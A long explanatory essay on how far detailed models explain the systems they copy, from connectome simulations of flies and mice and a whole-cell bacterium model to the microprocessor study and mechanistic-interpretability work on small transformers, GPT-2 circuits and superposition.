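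The failures have plausible causes. A cell called Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis, but not the simulated one. Phantom inhibits a cell called Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a cell that helps drive the motor neuron. In a live fly, Phantom may work by silencing Scapula. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also got a cell called Usnea wrong, and that cell probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

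Both models do best on coarse questions, such as whether a neuron responds at all. Shiu and colleagues don't trust their model's absolute firing rates, and they expect it to fail for circuits with a lot of background inhibition or neuropeptide signalling. The fly model's success with taste therefore doesn't contradict the worm model's poor results, since the worm experiments measured influence across most of the head.

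### A mouse cortex and a bacterium

No complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain exists. The largest simulation of the mouse cortex ran in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications built it with the Allen Institute in Seattle. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The simulation divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the ion flow and voltage in each. The Allen Institute has published a film of the simulated cortex at rest.

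According to GeekWire, the builders drew on databases of cell types and connections. The connection atlas maps pathways between regions, not links between individual neurons, so the simulated synapses don't correspond one by one to those of any real mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the simulation a technical milestone, which seems fair because simulating a cortex at rest tests the software and the computer much more than it tests the biology.

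Researchers have tested smaller models more thoroughly. In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and colleagues published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. They adjusted its synapses until the neurons fired at rates like those in live mice. They then compared how strongly the model's neurons responded to different moving stripes with recordings from real neurons.

Modellers have also tried to reproduce a bacterium part by part. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. The model consists of 28 submodels for processes such as metabolism and DNA replication, rather than a network of similar units. The submodels run separately for one simulated second at a time and then exchange results. The team took more than 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications.

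They disabled each gene in turn in the simulation, and the model's predictions of whether the cell could live without it matched experiments 79% of the time. Biologists had concluded in 2006 that the bacterium needs about four-fifths of its genes, so always answering "essential" would have scored about as well, though without identifying any of the genes the cell can spare. The model's errors were also useful. When mutants grew at a different rate from the simulation, Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues worked out which enzymes must run faster or slower than they did in the model, and later measurements supported some of those estimates.

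In 2022 Zane Thornburg and colleagues published a model of an even simpler cell, which other biologists had made by reducing a bacterium to 493 genes. A cell with fewer genes has fewer processes to model correctly.

### Different parameters, same recordings

Even a model that matches every recording may have the wrong parameters. Suppose a signal of 1 reaches a hidden neuron, which multiplies it by u and passes it to a second neuron, which multiplies it by v. An experimenter records only the second neuron and gets 6. This fits u = 2 and v = 3, but also u = 1 and v = 6, or u = 6 and v = 1. Longer recordings don't help, because the second neuron's activity depends only on the product uv. Statisticians say that u and v are not identifiable from these data. (In the sloppy models described earlier, the data do distinguish between parameter settings, but often only just.)

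If the experimenter stimulates the hidden neuron directly, raising its activity by 1, the second neuron's activity rises by 3, 6 or 1, depending on which setting is right. Recording the hidden neuron would also show which setting is right. The ambiguity therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the second neuron's normal activity, but it is serious for someone designing a drug that acts on the hidden neuron.

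The 50 versions of the fly's visual system have this problem. T4c neurons respond to upward motion in a real fly. The trained versions fall into three groups, in which T4c prefers upward motion, downward motion or neither. All have the same wiring, and the groups' average errors on the film clips are 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The error of the correct, upward group is less than half a percent below that of the downward group. These two groups differ in whether the Mi4 and Mi9 cells, which inhibit T4c, respond to light coming on or going off. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that measuring T4c alone is enough to identify the correct group, which also determines how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

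*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies networks whose wiring is known but whose individual neurons' properties are not. The wiring alone is often not enough to predict a network's activity, because the same wiring allows many patterns. But recordings from a small subset of neurons can identify the right pattern, and the number of neurons required depends on the dimensionality of the activity rather than the size of the network.

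Dimensionality here means the number of independent patterns that combine to make up the activity. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of the same ten patterns, recordings from ten well-chosen neurons show the strength of every pattern at each moment. The known wiring then helps to determine how the unrecorded neurons mix the patterns.

The estimates for small animals are encouraging. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 dimensions for the worm, a tenth of its neuron count, and hundreds for the zebrafish, less than a thousandth of its neuron count. Estimates for the mouse range from about 10,000 to a million. Dimension estimates also tend to grow as researchers record more neurons, so today's figures for large brains may be too low.

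Sparse wiring can make it easier to predict a network's activity from its connections. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, then trained copies on the same task, keeping which units were connected but not the strengths of the connections. When each unit had 10% of the possible connections, activity in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with activity in the originals. At 80%, the correlation was 0.38, because there were many more ways to do the task. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

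Without a wiring diagram, researchers need more recordings. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani (2019) tried to reconstruct a digit-recognizing network from the activity of some of its units. The reconstruction worked with considerably fewer than all the units, and many recordings of small random groups did surprisingly well. Arani concluded that researchers would have to record far more neurons than they do to reconstruct a real nervous system.

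General biological knowledge also rules out some wrong models. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a test with two simulated networks that have different wiring but similar activity. Networks trained to copy that activity better predicted the effects of an intervention if they were built to match two facts about the cortex: a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, and some kinds of neuron connect only to nearby cells.

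The number of circuits that fit also depends on how much error the researcher allows. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a connectome-based model for small sets of neurons that could do a task without the rest. With an error tolerance of 0.05, only the previously published circuit passed. At 0.10, at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons passed.

### The microprocessor

Much of this work assumes that enough data will lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that assumption on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor's behaviour is simple and well known, so the wiring was enough to build an exact simulation. The simulation can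 run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor without noise, at about 1.5 gigabytes per simulated second.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

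They first disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might destroy small parts of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

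Other methods also found patterns that looked meaningful:

- Sorting transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip physically has only one.
- Some transistors switched more often at particular brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen, just as visual neurons prefer certain stimuli. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness.
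- Pairs of transistors had very weak correlations, yet groups of 64 switched together in ways that independent transistors would not. Recordings from brains look similar.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.

Granger causality tests whether one region influences another by checking whether the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results of arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers, which certainly exists, and for *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

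Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct but give little idea of how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording admit that brains differ from processors in many ways, and evolution didn't design brains to be readable. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of part, no randomness and a small number of modules. A better objection is that the experiments were crude. The simulation ran only the start-up of each game, which uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation,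 and that someone who already understood binary numbers might have been able to look for an adder.

So the study is evidence against collecting data and hoping that standard analyses will reveal the design. Engineers understand the chip, so the study isn't evidence that it is beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists first try their methods on systems like this, where they can check the answer.

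### Prediction and understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks neuroscientists are trading understanding for accuracy. One example in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) is working out from activity in the motor cortex which way an animal or a patient intends to move an arm. For nearly three decades researchers used a method from 1986 in which each neuron has a preferred direction and its firing counts as evidence for movement in that direction.

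Take four neurons that prefer right, up, left and down, and suppose each fires 10 + 8 cos θ times a second, where θ is the angle between the movement and its preference. If the arm moves diagonally up and to the right, the first two fire about 15.7 times and the other two about 4.3 times. Adding up arrows of those lengths gives an arrow at 45 degrees, which is correct. The method assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly, and they aren't. With a second neuron that prefers right, the answer drops to about 23 degrees. But anyone can see why it is wrong and in which direction. (When people use the method to control a device in real time, the brain learns to compensate.)

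Recurrent networks now do this task faster and more accurately, without any assumption about what the neurons represent. Chirimuuta describes a similar change in research on vision. Early models added up the light in different parts of a cell's field of view, which worked for dots and bars but not for photographs. Networks trained on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film predict responses to new images much better, but nobody can write down the function they compute in a form a scientist could think about.

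Chirimuuta counts a model as intelligible if a scientist can tell roughly what it will do without doing the exact calculation, a test she takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. The four-neuron model passes easily. She argues that a large network would fail even if someone extracted its equations, because they would have too many terms. In the published version of her paper, she concludes that such models are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". This is close to Dutton and Starbuck's version of Bonini's paradox, with accuracy in place of completeness, though she limits her conclusion to cases like these.

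Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, quote that sentence and more or less accept it for individual models. But they deny that this prevents neuroscientists from understanding the brain, because understanding a model is different from understanding what it represents. In their example, five factors determine how a system behaves. Bob's model adds two numbers. He does this perfectly in his head, but the model's predictions are bad. Alice's model has all five factors. She muddles the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better than Bob does, although he understands his model better than she understands hers.

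I don't think this example would persuade Chirimuuta. It measures understanding by prediction, and she disputes the link between the two. Alice can also do most of her sum, whereas nobody can do even a muddled version of a million-parameter calculation in their head. Crook and Kästner have two further criteria for understanding a system, the ability to answer a wide range of questions about it and to intervene in it, and they say that whether complex models help in practice is an empirical matter. They have a good case that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

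The fly network provides some of the empirical evidence they ask for. After training it, Lappalainen and colleagues examined the signals arriving at a T4c neuron. Excitation comes quickly from the centre of the area the neuron responds to, and inhibition comes more slowly from above the centre. When a bright edge moves up, it reaches the centre first, and the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. When the edge moves down, it reaches the upper area first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Anyone who knows this can tell which direction the neuron responds to without running the model, so this part of the network passes de Regt's test and also predicts well.

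This case is favourable because experimenters had already worked out most of that mechanism in live flies, so the researchers knew what to look for, and because each unit in the model represents a known neuron. Chirimuuta's argument is about networks whose units don't represent anything in particular. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues recommend asking separately whether people can understand a model and whether they can understand how it corresponds to the brain. For example, researchers often compare the layers of an image-recognition network with successive areas of the primate visual system. But according to Colaço and colleagues, Sexton and Love found in 2022 that brain activity could replace the network's own activity only in a late layer, even when the brain activity came from an early visual area. Someone could therefore explain every layer of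 that network and still not know how much of the explanation applies to the brain.

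## Complete explanations of small networks, and the cost of finding them

Jonas and Kording advised neuroscientists to try their methods first on systems where they can check the answer. Interpretability researchers do this with tiny networks trained on exact tasks such as arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, a network that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, like a clock with 113 hours. The network is a small transformer, the type used in today's language models, with four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 ordinary hidden units (an MLP layer).

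They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, which it could not have achieved just by memorizing the training pairs.

### Addition on a circle

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × ka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Since a full turn returns to the same point, the sum and its remainder after division by 113 sit at the same place on the circle. Nanda and colleagues found that the network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

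For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 50 is 70.1° and the angle for 80 is 328.1°. They add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Here that gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.79, the cosine of 38.2°.

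Each possible answer c then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between the sum and c. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would be a poor guide, because 25 sits only about 3° from 17 at frequency 14 and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
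| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The table counts all five frequencies equally, which slightly simplifies the real network. With this simplification, no wrong answer scores higher than 33 does.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network, whose original loss was tiny, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the signal had been making the predictions worse. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. According to the explanation, the output weights use just ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each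 frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how units that only add and cut off at zero turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a closely related network that has fixed attention and adds modulo 59.

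That network uses a variant that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had named the "pizza" algorithm, to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm above. It averages the two points on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at half the angle of the sum, so the hidden layer has to double the angle. Each hidden unit responds to directions near its own preferred angle and adds to the scores of answers near twice that angle. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly, so summing the units' contributions is like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is the cosine that the algorithm needs, multiplied by two-thirds.

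### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Interventions show that an explanation is roughly right, but they don't measure how much it leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this by using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Running a small network on every input proves its accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less calculation. The paper therefore scores an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

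"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention head and no hidden layer, and are right 99.92% of the time on average. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 7, 20, 41 and 42, then 42 gets about 77% of the attention and 41 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 42.

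There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network correctly picks 42 whenever the other free places all hold the same smaller number, whether 41, 20 or any other, then it must also pick 42 when they hold a mixture of smaller numbers. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last (which the network uses to direct its attention) and one other. Further shortcuts assume more of the explanation, for instance that attention depends only on the size of a number.

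| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat more parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention and direct-path matrices as well | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. After that, the guarantee falls quickly. The last three proofs are all about the same length, but their guarantees range from 70.2% down to 28.3%. In some of the proofs that simplify the most, the guarantee drops to practically zero.

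Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length. One group of proofs assumes that a single direction, representing the size of the number, accounts for the whole attention pattern. Networks that came closer to satisfying this assumption tended to have better guarantees, as they should if the guarantee measures the quality of an explanation. However, the trend was clear for only some of the proofs.

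### Small errors with no pattern

The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves part of the network unexplained. In these networks, the attention pattern is the product of several matrices. Each is close to a simple matrix, with a small remainder that has no visible structure, and their product is also close to simple. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. Gross and colleagues found that the error in this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the true error.

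For example, suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, each with an error of 0.01 in an unknown direction. The total error is typically about 0.01 × √1000, or 0.3, if the directions are random, but it is 10 if they are all the same. Ruling out the second case for a particular set of numbers generally means adding them up, which is the calculation the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

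The same thing happened with modular addition. Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that their rectangles match the true area to within 3–5%. From their explanation alone, they could prove only that the error is below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The explanation looks right, and the bound is loose mostly because they could not find a way to show, with little computation, that rectangles packed too tightly in one place make up for gaps next to them.

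Two papers from 2026 take opposite approaches to the problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to replace the proofs that people previously had to write by hand for each network and task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as a shared set of features. In principle, a general recipe can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives useful bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, because the errors grow too large as they pass through it.

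The other approach gives estimates without certainty. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate approximately how each layer changes it. They track averages, how pairs of units vary together, and, when they need more precision, higher-order patterns. The method assumes that unexplained errors are random and so mostly cancel. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. But those networks had random weights, where that assumption is safest. Training creates structure, and an estimate that overlooks some of it may be badly wrong without any warning.

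### Thirty-two parameters understood, 432 not

The second group works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network the researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put a lot of work into understanding the next, which had 432, but failed.

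They count an explanation as full if it leaves no more surprise than training can account for. Their smallest worked example is a network with ten parameters that picks the second largest of two numbers, i.e. the smaller one, and errs about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients vary across six regions of inputs. In four of these regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,000.

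Establishing all this takes 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons and 22 for the two near-coincidences. The total, 40 bits, is about as much selection as training plausibly had to supply to produce such a network, so nothing is left to explain.

Checking regions one by one works only because there are so few of them. Their number grows exponentially with depth, and a network that processes a longer sequence is effectively deeper. The researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region of the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input.

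The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and finds the second largest 95.3% of the time. ARC could understand five of its 16 hidden units. One holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others hold the largest number with some other position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that don't match anything in the handmade one, and the approximations get worse with each unit added. The researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as they could by running it on samples.

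This standard is much stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues used, so the results don't show that networks become impossible to understand somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters. Whether a network can be understood depends less on its size than on how much of it follows a pattern. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be written on one page because the task has a compact mathematical solution that gradient descent happened to find.

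### Names in GPT-2 small

For larger models, researchers usually explain one behaviour instead of the whole network. In 2022 Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is an OpenAI language model from 2019 with about 120 million parameters. It assigns a much higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John".

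They traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared. A second group moves this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing other names. On average, the full model scores the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one. The circuit alone gives a difference of 3.10, or 87% of that. Because the scores are logarithmic, the ratio between the two probabilities falls from about 35 to about 22. The averages retain whatever the sentences have in common, and the team left the MLP layers running. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two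 names in sentences of this form, but not why it predicts a name at all.

The explanation implied that the model should make more mistakes if an extra sentence repeated Mary's name as well, because this would interfere with the detection of duplicates. On such prompts, the model ranked the wrong name higher more than a fifth of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. But when the team removed the name movers, which were supposed to do the copying, the preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had done little before took over. The team added these backup heads to the circuit, but it was still incomplete. An automated search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

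Later work has partly confirmed the circuit. In 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues found a similar one in the larger GPT-2 medium, and about 78% of that circuit's heads were also used in a different task, naming the colour of an object. The model was bad at the colour task, but adjusting four heads as the names circuit suggested raised its accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. This result is strong because a mistaken account of the circuit would be unlikely to help repair a second behaviour.

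The 87% figure has held up less well. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that scores like this depend heavily on details of the test, such as whether the experimenter removes heads or single connections, and what replaces them. In the same year Jatin Nainani and colleagues tried prompts on which the published algorithm should fail. The circuit still worked because of a mechanism missing from the original explanation, which had identified the right heads but had not fully described what they do.

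### Letters in Chinchilla

In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that had outperformed Gopher. They studied only the last step of answering a multiple-choice question, in which the model has already selected an answer and finds the matching letter. The methods still worked at this size. A few dozen of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads and MLP layers were mostly responsible for producing the letter.

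The team then studied what the most important heads respond to. Some of them attend to the right answer's label and copy its letter. On ordinary questions, the signals that guide them can be reduced to a few dimensions without any loss of performance, and these seemed to represent something like "the second item in the list". If that were the whole explanation, changing the letters should not matter. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the explanation held only in part.

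Outsiders could not repeat the study, because DeepMind never released Chinchilla. In 2024, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues found a broadly similar arrangement in several open models. Attention in a few middle layers determines the letter, and a small number of later heads raise its probability. Neither study explains how a model knows the answer, which depends on stored facts about the world. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

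### Searching for the smallest circuit

All of this took skilled people a long time. Nanda and colleagues warn that even their small network needed a great deal of manual work. A computer could do the search, but it could not try every subset of 144 heads, because there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many natural versions of the search problem are intractable for networks made only of ordinary layers, without attention. One version asks for the smallest set of units that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. No fast method can always find that set unless NP-complete problems have a fast solution. Finding a set that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate may require a search through the inputs. Many of these problems stay hard even when the network is shallow, the circuit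 is small, or an approximate answer is enough.

A network built from committees, like the ones in Blum and Rivest's puzzle, shows where the difficulty comes from. It has one hidden unit per person and, in the next layer, one unit per committee, which is active if at least one member's unit is active. The output is "yes" if every committee unit is active. If an input activates every person's unit, a circuit must keep at least one member of each committee to preserve the "yes". For the committees {1, 2} and {2, 3}, keeping person 2 is enough. For a long list of committees, choosing the fewest people that include a member of each is a well-known NP-hard problem.

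The obvious shortcut is to delete units one at a time and put back any whose loss changes the output. Deleting person 2 first leaves 1 and 3, neither of which can be removed, even though a smaller circuit would work. Attention heads add a complication because some of those in the names circuit make the right answer less likely. Removing one of these heads can make a broken circuit work again, so a unit that seemed essential may later become unnecessary.

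Adolfi and his colleagues also proved that some more modest tasks are easy. One is finding a working circuit in which at least one unit is indispensable. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so removing units one at a time in a fixed order must make the output go wrong at some step. Repeatedly halving the range of steps finds such a step in about 20 runs for a million units. The circuit left just before that step may still be enormous, so it explains little by itself.

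These theorems concern only the worst case. So did the older theorems about training, and people trained large networks anyway. Researchers also need only a reasonably small circuit, not the smallest one. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a program that removes a connection if doing so hardly changes the network's output. On a task that involves comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. People had previously found all 68 by hand.

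The comparison with training is a little too optimistic, though, because success is harder to check for a circuit. Low loss on new data shows that training succeeded, even though theorems show it can be hard in the worst case. But a circuit that matches the network on a thousand prompts may fail on the next one, as the retests of the names circuit suggest, and such tests don't show whether a much simpler circuit exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) closes part of this gap by using neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the network over a continuous region of inputs. So far the experiments cover vision models, and verification requires much more computation as networks grow.

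### Two explanations of the same network

A search may also find more than one explanation that works. The nine-parameter network computes "either but not both" with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The rival explanation, "one alone", was wrong for that network, but it is right for a network with h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₄ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and the output h₃ + h₄. A third network can combine all four units, with the output h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, which is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

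Removing h₃ and h₄ leaves a circuit that gives the correct answer for every input, if outputs above one-half count as yes. Someone who finds this circuit concludes that the network computes "either but not both". Removing h₁ and h₂ also leaves a circuit that is correct on every input, but someone who finds that one concludes that the network computes "one alone". Both circuits are as small as possible.

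In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, such as one with two hidden layers of three units that computes the same either-but-not-both function. They tried both of the usual methods. One finds a circuit and then interprets it, and the other starts from a possible algorithm and looks for units that behave like its variables when somebody intervenes on them. Each method produced many explanations that passed the tests perfectly but contradicted each other, either by describing different algorithms or by locating the same algorithm in different places. In the terms used earlier for models of the brain, the explanation was not identifiable.

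One more test resolves the ambiguity in the four-unit network. Removing h₁ and h₂ leaves the behaviour intact, so the first circuit is sufficient but not necessary, and the full explanation is that the network has two circuits that each produce the behaviour. Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small in much the same way. This doesn't refute the result, because many of the conflicting explanations had also passed intervention tests, but it suggests that some of the conflict comes from looking for a single circuit in a network that contains several.

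A richer task than one with four inputs would probably leave fewer candidate explanations. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that circuit analyses of large language models also produce several distinct descriptions of one behaviour, depending on how the researcher carries out the analysis. Modular addition shows how a test can favour the wrong candidate. The outputs of the network that Yip and colleagues studied fit the clock formula better (R² = 0.98) than the pizza formula (0.86), but the main part of the network's internal calculation follows the pizza algorithm. That algorithm works poorly when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and has no clear direction. A weaker signal at twice the frequency compensates for this, and the combined output looks like the clock formula's.

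Changing the training settings can also lead networks to learn different circuits for the same addition task, according to earlier studies described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The paper proposes that these circuits are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, some explanations that look incompatible may agree at that level and differ only in finer detail.

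Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that it may not always be necessary for an explanation to be unique. If two explanations make the same correct predictions about every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. The choice matters when two explanations differ on an input or intervention that nobody has tried, especially for someone who wants to know whether a model will behave in a new situation.

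Compact proofs offer one way to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied them to a dispute over how networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. One team had concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another had concluded that they sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either explanation.

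They then found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The weights contain sets of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a four-dimensional sphere, and each rearrangement only shuffles the points within a set. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of points. A proof based on this structure runs three times faster than trying every input, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The guarantee is weaker for the others, which could mean either that the explanation does not fit those networks or that it fits but the proof underestimates their accuracy.

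## Whether single neurons in large networks have readable meanings

A large network would be much easier to explain if its smallest parts, the hidden units that interpretability researchers call neurons, had readable meanings. Green complained that there was probably no particular reason why a network contained unit 123. For several years most researchers agreed that single neurons in large networks were a poor place to look for meaning, but in October 2026 a researcher who had helped establish that view argued that it was mistaken.

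### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early studies of image networks found "cat neurons" and "dog neurons", which each responded to pictures of one kind of thing. But The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that when DeepMind's researchers deleted neurons from networks, deleting the readable ones made little difference to performance.

Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. A 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that this neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic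 citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features to store than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. The activations of d neurons define a point in a d-dimensional space, and a feature can be any direction in that space. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

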